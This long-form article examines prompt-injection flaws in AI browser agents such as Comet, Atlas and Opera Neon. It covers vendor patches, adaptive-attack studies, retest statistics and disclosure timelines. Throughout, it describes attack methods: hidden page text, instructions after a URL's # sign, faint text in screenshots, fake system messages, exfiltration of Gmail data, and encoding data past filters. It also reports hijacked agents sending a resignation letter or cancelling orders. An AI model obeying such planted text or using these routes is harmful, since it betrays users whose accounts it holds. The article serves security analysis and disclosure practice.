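| The route is closed | It changes the code so that the text never reaches the model, or so that a hijacked agent cannot take the harmful step | That no wording works by this route, unless the code has a bug |
| The class of attack is prevented | Nobody has a method for a model that reads strangers' text and can use the user's accounts | Nothing yet |

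An attack route can be closed either where the agent reads malicious text or where it acts on it. HashJack, which hides instructions after the # sign in a URL, failed on Claude's Chrome extension because the extension cannot directly read that text, so rewording the instructions would not have helped. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, so a hijacked agent could no longer open them.

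In a more recent case, the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT agents working for different accounts ran in separate containers but could all reach one internal service and leave notes there. An attacker could put instructions in the notes, get a victim's agent to read them, and collect the victim's email through the same service. OpenAI retired that service, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Check Point warned that other platforms may have the same design.

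A fix that closes off a route for attackers is made in code, so outsiders can test it like any other code, and it can fail in the usual ways. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, for example, restricts or disables features such as live browsing and agent mode so that a hijacked model has fewer ways to send data out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how Check Point got around it with pop-up windows that escaped the sandbox meant to contain them. OpenAI corrected the mistake on its servers, which it could do without deciding whether the model was now hard enough to persuade.

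Closing one route for prompt injection leaves the others open. Removing the text after the # sign in a URL doesn't block instructions in the page itself, and an agentic browser has to read pages.

### Why the class may stay open

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the clearest official explanation of why vendors cannot promise to prevent all prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published it on 8 December 2025. Its author, David C, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

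SQL injection is an old web flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never treat the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to prefer some instructions, or mark which text is data, but neither method guarantees that the model will follow the distinction.

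David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally fix this flaw, but he argues that it can't be fully fixed in a language model. He says developers should instead limit what the model can do, using safeguards that don't themselves depend on a language model. He advises organisations to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and of filters that look for known bad phrases. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

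Willison writes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper remedy, so he leaves open the possibility of a better design. His favourite candidate is CaMeL, a research design from Google and ETH Zürich that protects the agent through the structure of the system around the model. Brave's Sahib has said that his team knows of it.

### What a clean retest shows

Suppose a researcher repeats the reported attack *k* times after a patch and it fails every time. If the attack still works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

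(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. This approximation is slightly too high for small numbers of tests, so the table uses the exact formula. The table's last column shows how many victims an attacker could expect if the true rate were that high and 1,000 people asked their agents to read the page.

| Retests, all clean | Highest success rate still compatible | Expected victims among 1,000 |
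|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 59 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a researcher who has seen an attack fail 20 times in a row cannot rule out that it succeeds one time in eight. Running those 20 attempts can take an afternoon with a slow agent.

A few retests can show that a patch helped, but not that the attack is gone. If an attack worked half the time before the patch and the patch did nothing, the attack would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ = 0.031). Brave may have had roughly this level of evidence on 13 August, and "appears to be patched" was suitably cautious.

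The formula also works only if nothing changes between attempts. ActiveFence suspected that Comet had switched to a smaller model partway through its tests, and an old count no longer applies once a vendor replaces the model. Vendors can deal with this much more easily than outsiders, because they can run thousands of automated attempts against each new version.

All of this concerns one piece of text, which an attacker is free to change.

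### What happens when the attacker rewrites the text

Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker sees how the defence responds and adjusts. The best-known study of such attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

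Two of those defences resemble what Brave recommended for Comet. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates against them were as low as 1 per cent for a fixed set of attacks, but above 95 per cent for adaptive ones. Of the four detectors tested, which screen text before it reaches the model, three let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent. In a competition the researchers also held, more than 500 people collectively broke every scenario they were given.

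These conditions were demanding because the attackers had plenty of computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the rates can't be compared across defences. Their narrower claim is that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is sound.

Perplexity's researchers, with colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers universities, have since tested the idea on browser agents in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026). They collected injections that a deployed browser agent had met on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and tried them on seven models working as agents, with 1,024 tasks for each. The original texts succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks. When an automated attacker revised each failed text using feedback from the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total, success rose to between 30.66 and 95.41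 per cent.

The two most resistant models did much better when the attacker wanted an action, such as changing a file or sending a message, than when the attacker wanted a wrong answer. Action attacks succeeded 7.90 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.52 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5. The results are therefore less bleak for the harms that bounty programmes care about most, though a 28 per cent success rate for unauthorised actions would still be a serious problem in a product.

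Visual attacks on agents follow a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one defence, SnapGuard, failed to protect a browser agent 15.9 per cent of the time against the original attacks and 80.6 per cent of the time against rewritten ones. The failure rate of another defence, DeAction, rose only from 70.4 to 74.1 per cent, mainly because the original attacks already worked so often.

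| Defence or agent | Original attacks that succeed | Rewritten attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent | 2.05% | 30.66% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 as an agent | 0.49% | 65.23% | Chen and colleagues |
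| Kimi K2 as an agent | 0.59% | 95.41% | Chen and colleagues |
| SnapGuard with a browser agent | 15.9% | 80.6% | *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* |

A retest that only repeats the reported text measures what the middle column shows. For GPT-5.5, a tester would see one successful attack in about 200 tasks and might well call the flaw fixed.

A vendor's good test result can also stop holding when attackers get a better model, even if the defending model hasn't changed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack each of seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios over the first 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon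 attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66 per cent after the full 320. The other six models resisted in 1 to 10 per cent.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model and chose harmless goals, so the model's caution about obvious harm did not help it. Real products should resist such attacks better. In a smaller test with those protections on, an older Gemini model, and a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

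Human attackers also fail most of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least resistant. But even at 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 independent attempts (0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.5).

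An attacker can make those attempts in private by installing an agentic browser, practising on their own account and putting only the successful version on a public page, where it may work on a large share of visitors. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections, let it practise on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, and then used it to attack the real one. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model got the machine to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Practice does leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed actions, since an attacker will usually need to refine the text first.

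*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works best when its developers can specify exactly what it should look for. LayerX, for example, got past Comet's check on outgoing data by having the assistant encode the data first.

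### What Perplexity changed after its audit

Perplexity had good warning of this from the April 2025 audit, in which Trail of Bits mapped where the assistant could move data between the user's computer, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which run the agent. Trail of Bits then wrote pages that exploited those paths. The pages used fake system or user messages, fake guidance on summarising and fake security checks, often in combination. Every demonstration began with a request for a summary and ended with the theft of Gmail messages.

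Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said Trail of Bits' audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Three months later, Brave's attack on Comet also began with a request for a summary and ended with the agent reading Gmail. One of Trail of Bits' five recommendations was to set clear boundaries between instructions and outside content, and Brave found that Comet still lacked them. Perplexity may well have blocked the specific pages Trail of Bits wrote, but a stranger's page could still make the agent read the user's inbox and send out what it found.

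Blocking the data's path would have been a better fix than targeting the wording of the injected instructions. In most of the demonstrations, the agent opened one of the testers' pages, which redirected it to Gmail, and then carried what it found there back to the testers' site. A rule in the code against moving data from Gmail to an unrelated site would have stopped all of these attacks, however the instructions were disguised. Chrome later applied the same principle by limiting which sites its agent may read and act on.

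Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity's blog post and paper for details of the changes. According to Evoke Security (2025), Comet has several layers of protection: it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and it notifies the user when it detects something suspicious. Perplexity then added BrowseSafe, which it presents as a further set of defences.

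Asking for confirmation limits what a hijacked agent can do, since it has to get past a person. Detection only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models they prompted to act as detectors, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of clean pages. Their own small detector did much better on text, wrongly flagging 1.35 to 7.40 per cent of clean pages. Recognising an attack evidently doesn't stop a model from following it. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model obeyed an injection as an agent, the same model had identified that injection as an attack when asked separately.

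### OpenAI's continuous hardening of Atlas

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the December 2025 update to Atlas as part of a repeating process, not a final fix. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker reads the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expects to find many attacks before they do. It then trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked and uses records of them to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

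In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email containing a prompt injection in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. After the update, the agent detects the injection, and Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* also notes this. OpenAI had already sent the retrained model to all Atlas users when it published the example.

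This approach does more than block one email, because training on many attacks should also help against similar ones. Later figures support this. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, and by July 2026 it succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent. An outsider relying only on retests would need about 6,000 without a failure to confirm a rate that low.

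These figures are favourable, though, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the 0.05 per cent covers direct injections, while most of the danger in a browser comes from indirect ones. Results also depend heavily on the attacker. In a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent and human testers in 13 per cent.

Zenity Labs, which sells security for AI agents, called OpenAI's work meaningful progress but objected that training covers only attacks someone has already seen. It also criticized the advice OpenAI gave users with the update, which was to browse logged out where possible, review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Zenity found that Atlas sometimes asked before opening a link in a message and sometimes just opened it, and noted that people who see many such requests start approving them by habit.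 An attacker who influences the agent might also influence what it asks the user to approve. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security raised a broader objection in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), saying that testing of this kind catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic".

Since Atlas closed, its agent features have moved to a Chrome extension that has about 7 million users and can act on sites where they are signed in, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Resistance to prompt injection that OpenAI trained into a model can carry over to the extension and to later models, but a safeguard in Atlas's own code protects the extension only if OpenAI rebuilds it there.

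### Lower risk and the word "patched"

Vendors argue that lowering the risk is the right standard for a fix, and the NCSC agrees. People still use email even though nobody has ended phishing. A change that cuts an attack's success rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent protects an extra 190 of every 1,000 people who encounter the attack. Refusing to credit that change because the rate is not zero would discourage useful work.

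The acceptable failure rate depends on what the agent can access. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company software. A 1 per cent rate is tolerable for an agent that summarises news while logged out, but hard to defend for one that can transfer money. Vendors seldom make this distinction when they announce a fix.

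The complaint about the word "patched" is a separate and stronger one. In ordinary software, users can stop worrying about a flaw once they have installed the patch. Someone who read in August 2025 that Perplexity had fixed the vulnerability could reasonably have gone back to summarising Reddit threads while logged in to Gmail, which Brave's tests suggested was still unsafe. Even if Dwyer's sentence was literally accurate, it could have misled a careful reader.

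OpenAI did better in its December post, where it used "patch" for specific exploits but also said that the problem is unlikely to go away and that firm guarantees are difficult. Perplexity could have written that it had blocked the reported attack and that similar ones might still work. A vendor that has closed a route can name it and use the word "fixed" without much risk. If it has retrained a model, the useful facts are the attack success rate before and after, the number of attempts, whether the testers rewrote the attack text, and the model version. Vendors may worry that customers will compare such numbers unfairly, and some would, because the tests differ so much, but OpenAI still published its figures for GPT-5.6.

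The definition of the issue also affects whether a researcher is paid again, because Bugcrowd treats an issue that persists after its fix as a new finding with its own reward. If the issue was the route the injection took, a reworded injection shows that the fix failed and qualifies for that reward. If the issue was the reported text, a reworded injection is a different issue, and the vendor owes another payment only if it accepts each variant as a flaw. Brave's second report to Perplexity could have described a failed fix or a different issue, and the public record does not show how Perplexity classified it.

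## Publication, notice and deadlines

Ten reports from 2025 about flaws in AI browsers became public between 9 and 118 days after the researchers first contacted the vendor. In four cases, the vendor appeared to have fixed the flaw by then. The researchers only loosely followed security teams' long-standing customs about how long to wait before publishing.

### Customary deadlines

Google Project Zero is a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the details. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has committed to a fix within the next 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

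For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Set deadlines worked better. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a fix.

If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero makes the report public and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a bug the vendor does not treat as a security problem doesn't need to be kept secret, and it has found that vendors review reports more carefully because of this policy.

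In July 2025, Google Project Zero began a trial of earlier notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and give the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple software reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, evidence of attacks can shorten the wait, and a flaw that requires a difficult change, such as a new technical standard, can lengthen it. CERT/CC tells vendors its publication plans in advance and publishes their objections alongside its own assessment. It considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation.

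According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, most security reports become public 14 weeks after Google closes them as fixed. Until then, Google asks researchers to give reasonable notice before publishing, and those who don't usually lose the reward. The 14-week rule sets no date for reports that Google closes without a fix, as it did with HashJack.

None of these policies binds an outside researcher, though the terms of a bounty programme can.

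### From report to publication

Most of the dates below come from the researchers' own timelines. LayerX's post has no date on its current page, so the count ends on 4 October, when the post first appeared. ThaiCERT, the Thai response team, published its notice, *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025), two days later. SquareX's publication date comes from Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control*.

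| Researcher and product | Reported | Published | Days | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, Comet (page text) | 25 July | 20 August | 26 | Apparently patched; Brave later found the fix incomplete |
| Brave, Comet (screenshots) | 1 October | 21 October | 20 | No fix in Brave's timeline |
| Brave, Fellou | 20 August | 21 October | 62 | No fix in Brave's timeline |
| Brave, Opera Neon | 14 October | 23 October, by Opera | 9 | Fixed on 20 October |
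| ActiveFence, Comet | 16 September | 6 October | 20 | Report rejected, no fix |
| LayerX, Comet (CometJacking) | 27 August | 4 October | 38 | Report rejected; Perplexity later announced an undated patch |
| Cato, Comet (HashJack) | 30 July | 25 November | 118 | Fixed on 18 November |
| Cato, Copilot in Edge (HashJack) | 20 August | 25 November | 97 | Fixed by 27 October |
| Cato, Gemini in Chrome (HashJack) | 23 August | 25 November | 94 | Closed as intended behaviour, no fix |
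| SquareX, Comet (local commands) | 4 November | 19 November | 15 | No fix; Perplexity disabled the feature within about a day |

Six of the ten findings came out within CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, and only Cato waited longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The comparison is a little unfair to ActiveFence and LayerX, because Project Zero stops waiting once a vendor declines to fix something. Under that policy, ActiveFence could have published on 25 September, when Perplexity rejected its finding, but it waited another 11 days.

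The shortest waits before publication are harder to defend when the vendor had not rejected the report. Brave published the screenshot attack after 20 days and SquareX published after 15, and neither recorded a refusal from Perplexity.

Waiting longer did not reliably produce a fix. Opera took six days to fix the problem, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone there noticed the report. Brave recorded no response from Fellou in 62 days.

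### Brave's notices to Perplexity and Fellou

In August, 17 days after reporting the flaw, Brave told Perplexity that it would publish. Chaikin and Sahib call this a one-week notice, but the post appeared nine days later. By then Brave's last test had not reproduced the flaw, so the handling was close to ordinary coordinated disclosure.

Brave set a publication date much sooner for the next flaw. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack in which a web page carries instructions in faint blue letters on a yellow background. The user can't see them, but when the user takes a screenshot and asks Comet about it, the assistant reads and obeys them. Brave reported the flaw on 1 October and sent notice of publication the next day.

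Perplexity could hardly have assessed the report by then, but it had 19 days between the notice and publication, ten more than in August. Project Zero also states the deadline in its first message to a vendor, and vendors can plan more easily when they know the date from the start. The weakness of Brave's approach was the short wait, less than a quarter of Project Zero's 90 days. Brave already knew from the summer that Perplexity's first fix could be inadequate and need another round.

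Fellou had more time before the details became public. Brave reported the problem on 20 August, the day it published its first post about Comet, and released the details two months later. Brave's timeline for Fellou lists only those two dates. Fellou's assistant resisted some hidden instructions but trusted visible ones. Asking the browser to go to a page was enough to send the page's text to the model, even if the user didn't ask for a summary.

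The launch of ChatGPT Atlas on the same day brought the subject far more attention, but Brave seems to have chosen the date beforehand. It had given 21 October as its publication date in a report to Opera a week earlier.

### The Opera Neon delay

That report concerned Neon, Opera's agentic browser, which was then in Early Access. Text hidden by a page's styling instructed the assistant to open the user's Opera account page, copy the email address and send it to an outside server.

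Brave submitted the Opera Neon flaw through Bugcrowd on 14 October, and the report was closed as Not Applicable three days later. On 20 October, the day before the planned publication, Opera told Brave it had dismissed the report by accident and asked for more time. Brave agreed, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*. In its 21 October post, Brave said only that it was withholding a flaw in another browser at the vendor's request.

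Opera explained that its system had mistakenly rejected the submission as a placeholder because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, although it included a detailed proof of concept. Opera's staff found it during a routine check at about 11:30 UTC on 20 October and had a fix in production by 22:17 that day. Brave confirmed early the next morning that its attack no longer worked. Opera published on 23 October, and Brave followed on 31 October, the date given in Brave's *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing* series.

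Opera rated the flaw low-risk, partly because it could reproduce the attack only 10 per cent of the time. That low rate also makes the retest less reassuring. If the attack still worked one time in ten, five attempts would all fail 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and a tester would need 29 failed attempts in a row to rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Neither company said how many times Brave tried. Brave may also have found wording that worked more often than the 10 per cent Opera saw.

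Opera got extra time because someone checked the rejected reports. If the check had happened two days later, Brave would have published the flaw, which Opera fixed in an afternoon and evening.

### Withdrawing a post, and waiting without being asked

On 30 September, five days after Perplexity rejected its report, ActiveFence asked Perplexity for approval to publish. ActiveFence lists no reply, and it published on 6 October. Perplexity raised the flaw's severity three days later, and on 11 October ActiveFence took the post down so that Perplexity could fix the flaw. ActiveFence republished the post with more detail on 15 October.

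Removing the post made the method harder to find while Perplexity worked on a fix, but the post had already been online for five days, and its removal couldn't affect any copies made in that time. ActiveFence wrote in its update that it was still working with Perplexity to make sure the issue was fully resolved, so the fix may not have been complete when the post returned.

Cato had the opposite experience with Google. After Google closed the HashJack report as intended behaviour on 3 October, Cato sent its disclosure materials. Google acknowledged them and left the timing of publication to the researcher, according to Simonovich. This is consistent with Google's verdict, since a company that sees no flaw has no reason to ask for secrecy. It also matches Project Zero's rule for reports that a vendor declines to fix.

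Cato nevertheless waited until 25 November. Simonovich does not explain why, but HashJack worked on three vendors' products. Publishing the Chrome attack in October would also have revealed the attack on Comet, which could send out account details and which Perplexity did not finish fixing until 18 November. When several products share a weakness, publishing after one vendor's refusal can still put users of the others at risk.

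### The SquareX quarrel

SquareX, a browser security company, also reported a flaw in Comet unrelated to prompt injection. Comet contained an interface that could start programs and run commands on the user's computer, outside the sandbox that normally confines a browser. The interface used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Comet also had two built-in extensions, one for analytics and one for the agent's actions, which users could not see in the extensions panel or switch off. The agent's extension could call the interface.

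SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes the demonstration. The researchers installed a malicious extension that impersonated the analytics extension. It inserted a script into a Perplexity page, the script passed a command to the agent's extension, and that extension launched the WannaCry ransomware. No step involved prompt injection.

SquareX and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity received a usable report. SquareX says it notified Perplexity through the vulnerability disclosure programme on 4 November and heard nothing before it published on 19 November. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*) that SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document, with no context and no access. He said Perplexity replied that it could not open the document, asked for access and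 got no answer.

Both accounts could be honest if Perplexity's request went to an address that nobody at SquareX was watching. Neither company published the messages. The details of a flaw that could be used to run ransomware stayed behind a locked link for 15 days. Chrome's bounty rules tell researchers to attach demonstration files to the report and never link to them. Perplexity could have avoided the delay by requiring the same, and SquareX by trying another channel. When Cato could not reach Perplexity that summer, it also waited 15 days, but then opened a case with Bugcrowd.

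SquareX and Perplexity disagreed about user consent and about how much the attack required. Perplexity said that a person had to turn on developer mode and install the malware by hand, and that SquareX's video showed a human doing what SquareX attributed to the agent. It also called the claim that consent was missing "categorically false", saying that users set up local tools themselves, specify the exact command, and confirm any further command before the AI runs it.

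Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, replied in Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* that he had never claimed Comet installed the extension. He said the fake extension was only meant to show what the interface could do without breaking into Perplexity. He also said his team had installed no local tools and specified no commands, and that the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for Mac and Windows. SquareX said three outside researchers had reproduced it. Sharma argued that a real attacker would more likely exploit a scripting flaw on a Perplexity page or intercept the user's connection.

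Perplexity replied that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards. But the scripting route was plausible, since Hacktron had found a flaw of that kind in August. Any later flaw like it might have given an attacker access to the user's whole computer.

Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* quotes an outside expert, Litty, who took a position between the two. He thought built-in extensions were common and not a problem in themselves, but that nobody should be able to replace such a trusted component from the browser's extension settings, even in developer mode.

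Perplexity disabled the interface without announcement soon after SquareX published, and the demonstration then failed with a message that local MCP was not enabled. When asked, Perplexity confirmed the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". It said the publicity would lead many people to try their own attacks, and that one success would mean it had failed its users. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* quotes SquareX's reply, which welcomed the patch as "excellent news from a security perspective".

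The change suggests that Perplexity could have acted within a day of reading the report on 4 November. It does not prove that SquareX was right about consent, since disabling a little-used feature is an easy precaution. Perplexity's silence was a separate mistake, because it left users with no official statement of what Comet had been able to do. Sharma could only hope that Perplexity would not switch the interface back on without telling users.

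### Arguments for publishing early

Once a vendor has rejected a report, the researcher may have no patch to wait for before publishing. LayerX was in this position after Perplexity closed its CometJacking report. LayerX says Perplexity found no security impact, while Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025) describes the company as viewing the weakness as beyond its control to fix. Either way, no patch was coming. The second reason is worse for users because it implies a real danger that the vendor doesn't expect to remove.

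However, a rejection can be a mistake, as it was at Opera. A researcher who treats the first closure as final may expose people to a flaw that the vendor would have fixed. It makes sense to tell the vendor that the researcher will publish because the report was closed, and to give a date, which adds a week or two. ActiveFence did something similar when it asked for approval.

Publication also lets people protect themselves. People who know that a web page can steer Comet can stop asking for summaries while logged in to email, and a company can keep the browser off its computers. The number of people who needed the warning was growing. Perplexity had offered its paid version free to students and to PayPal and Venmo users, and ActiveFence wrote in its post that Perplexity had extended the offer to everyone the week before. Most of those people probably never saw a security company's blog, though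 a notice from a national response team such as ThaiCERT may have reached some of their employers.

Publicity may prompt vendors to act. Perplexity raised the severity of ActiveFence's finding three days after the post about it, and disabled an interface within about a day of SquareX criticising it. On 22 October, a day after Brave's second set of disclosures, Perplexity's security team published a post on mitigating prompt injection, as PPC Land reported. Atlas had also launched the day before, so Brave's disclosures may not have been the only reason for the post.

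Other vendors acted without publicity. Microsoft fixed HashJack a month before Cato published, and Opera had its fix ready before Brave's post, although Brave's deadline may have hurried it. Publicity also did not always lead vendors to act. On 20 October, LayerX sent Perplexity another report, about the injection disguised as a game, and Perplexity closed it without acting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Fellou did not respond to the same report on 30 October, nine days after Brave had publicly described a different flaw in its browser. Pressure seems to help most when a vendor can fix a flaw but has misjudged or overlooked the report.

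### Risks of publishing early

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed bugs does little to help attackers, because its reports usually cover one link in a chain of flaws and anyone with the skill to build the rest could probably find another bug. But the team also notes that some attackers wait for disclosed flaws that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic bugs.

Prompt injection is one of those easy cases, because anyone can copy the text from a blog post and paste it into a web page. Some of the 2025 posts included the wording, or enough of it to adapt. Publishing a working injection before the fix therefore helps an unskilled attacker more than a typical Project Zero report does. Perplexity's worry about copycats was reasonable, even if the company used it to explain an unannounced change.

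Users also have no patch to install while the vendor is still working on one, or if it has declined to act. They can only avoid the feature, and those who don't hear about the flaw are exposed to attackers who do.

Neither side has much evidence about actual harm. Perplexity told SecurityWeek in November that it knew of no attacks aimed at Comet users. That is mildly reassuring about the earlier posts, but a vendor might easily miss a successful injection because the agent acts through the user's own accounts.

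Researchers can reduce the risk by warning users about a flaw without publishing how to exploit it. Brave did this with Opera Neon, announcing that a flaw existed but withholding the details, much as Project Zero does in its trial. A researcher could also describe the kind of attack and its result, tell users which feature to avoid, and keep the text of the working attack private until the vendor has responded. That would have suited the screenshot attack, for which Brave listed no fix.

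Some researchers later waited much longer, with mixed results. On 20 October 2025, the security company ERNW reported to Mozilla that a malicious page title could steer the chatbot in Firefox's sidebar and make it leak a login code from the user's email. Mozilla acknowledged the deadline the next day. ERNW offered to postpone publication, and published on 16 June 2026, 239 days after its report. Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that Mozilla had by then limited the length of the titles it passed on, without telling ERNW in the bug tracker. This made an attack unlikely to work but left a stranger's text inside the user's prompt. LayerX also held back the disguised-game injection until June 2026, more than seven months after most of its reports. By then OpenAI had fixed it, but Anthropic's patch had failed, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had never replied.

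A shorter wait worked when the vendor answered promptly. Brave reported a flaw in Mozilla's Tabstack, a service that lets AI agents use the web, on 13 May 2026. Mozilla confirmed it the next day and deployed a fix on 1 June. Brave tested the fix and showed Mozilla the relevant part of its post before publishing. In *Hardening AI Web Agents*, Mozilla thanked Brave for "clean, professional coordination". Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* also covers the Mac typing assistant Cotypist. Brave reported that flaw on 1 June, notified the vendor of publication only three days later, and listed no fix. The short notice mattered less because Cotypist can only suggest words, which the user has to press a key to accept.

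### Researchers with something to sell

Most of the researchers had a commercial reason to publish. Brave, whose browser competes with Comet, ended its October post by promising to explain how it would bring agentic browsing to its 100 million users more securely. Brave also gained publicity; Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* lists coverage by TechCrunch, NBC News and CNET, among others.

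The security companies advertised more directly. SquareX invited readers to buy its product alongside its account of the Comet flaw, and Cato described which of its services would limit the damage from HashJack. LayerX sells a tool that checks for malicious links, the kind of attack it reported. Zscaler (2026) announced its purchase of SquareX in February, and Akamai (2026) completed its purchase of LayerX in July for about $205 million. Attention to AI browser flaws may have raised the two firms' value, though neither price can be traced to one report.

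These interests are a good reason to be wary of how the companies chose their targets, timed their posts and described the danger. They could also explain why a company would prefer to publish early, since a finding brings less attention after another company has published it. Brave stated no rule in its posts for its waits of 20, 26 and 62 days. Project Zero also works for a company with rivals, including Apple, but it announces the same deadline for everyone, which makes it much harder to accuse of favouritism.

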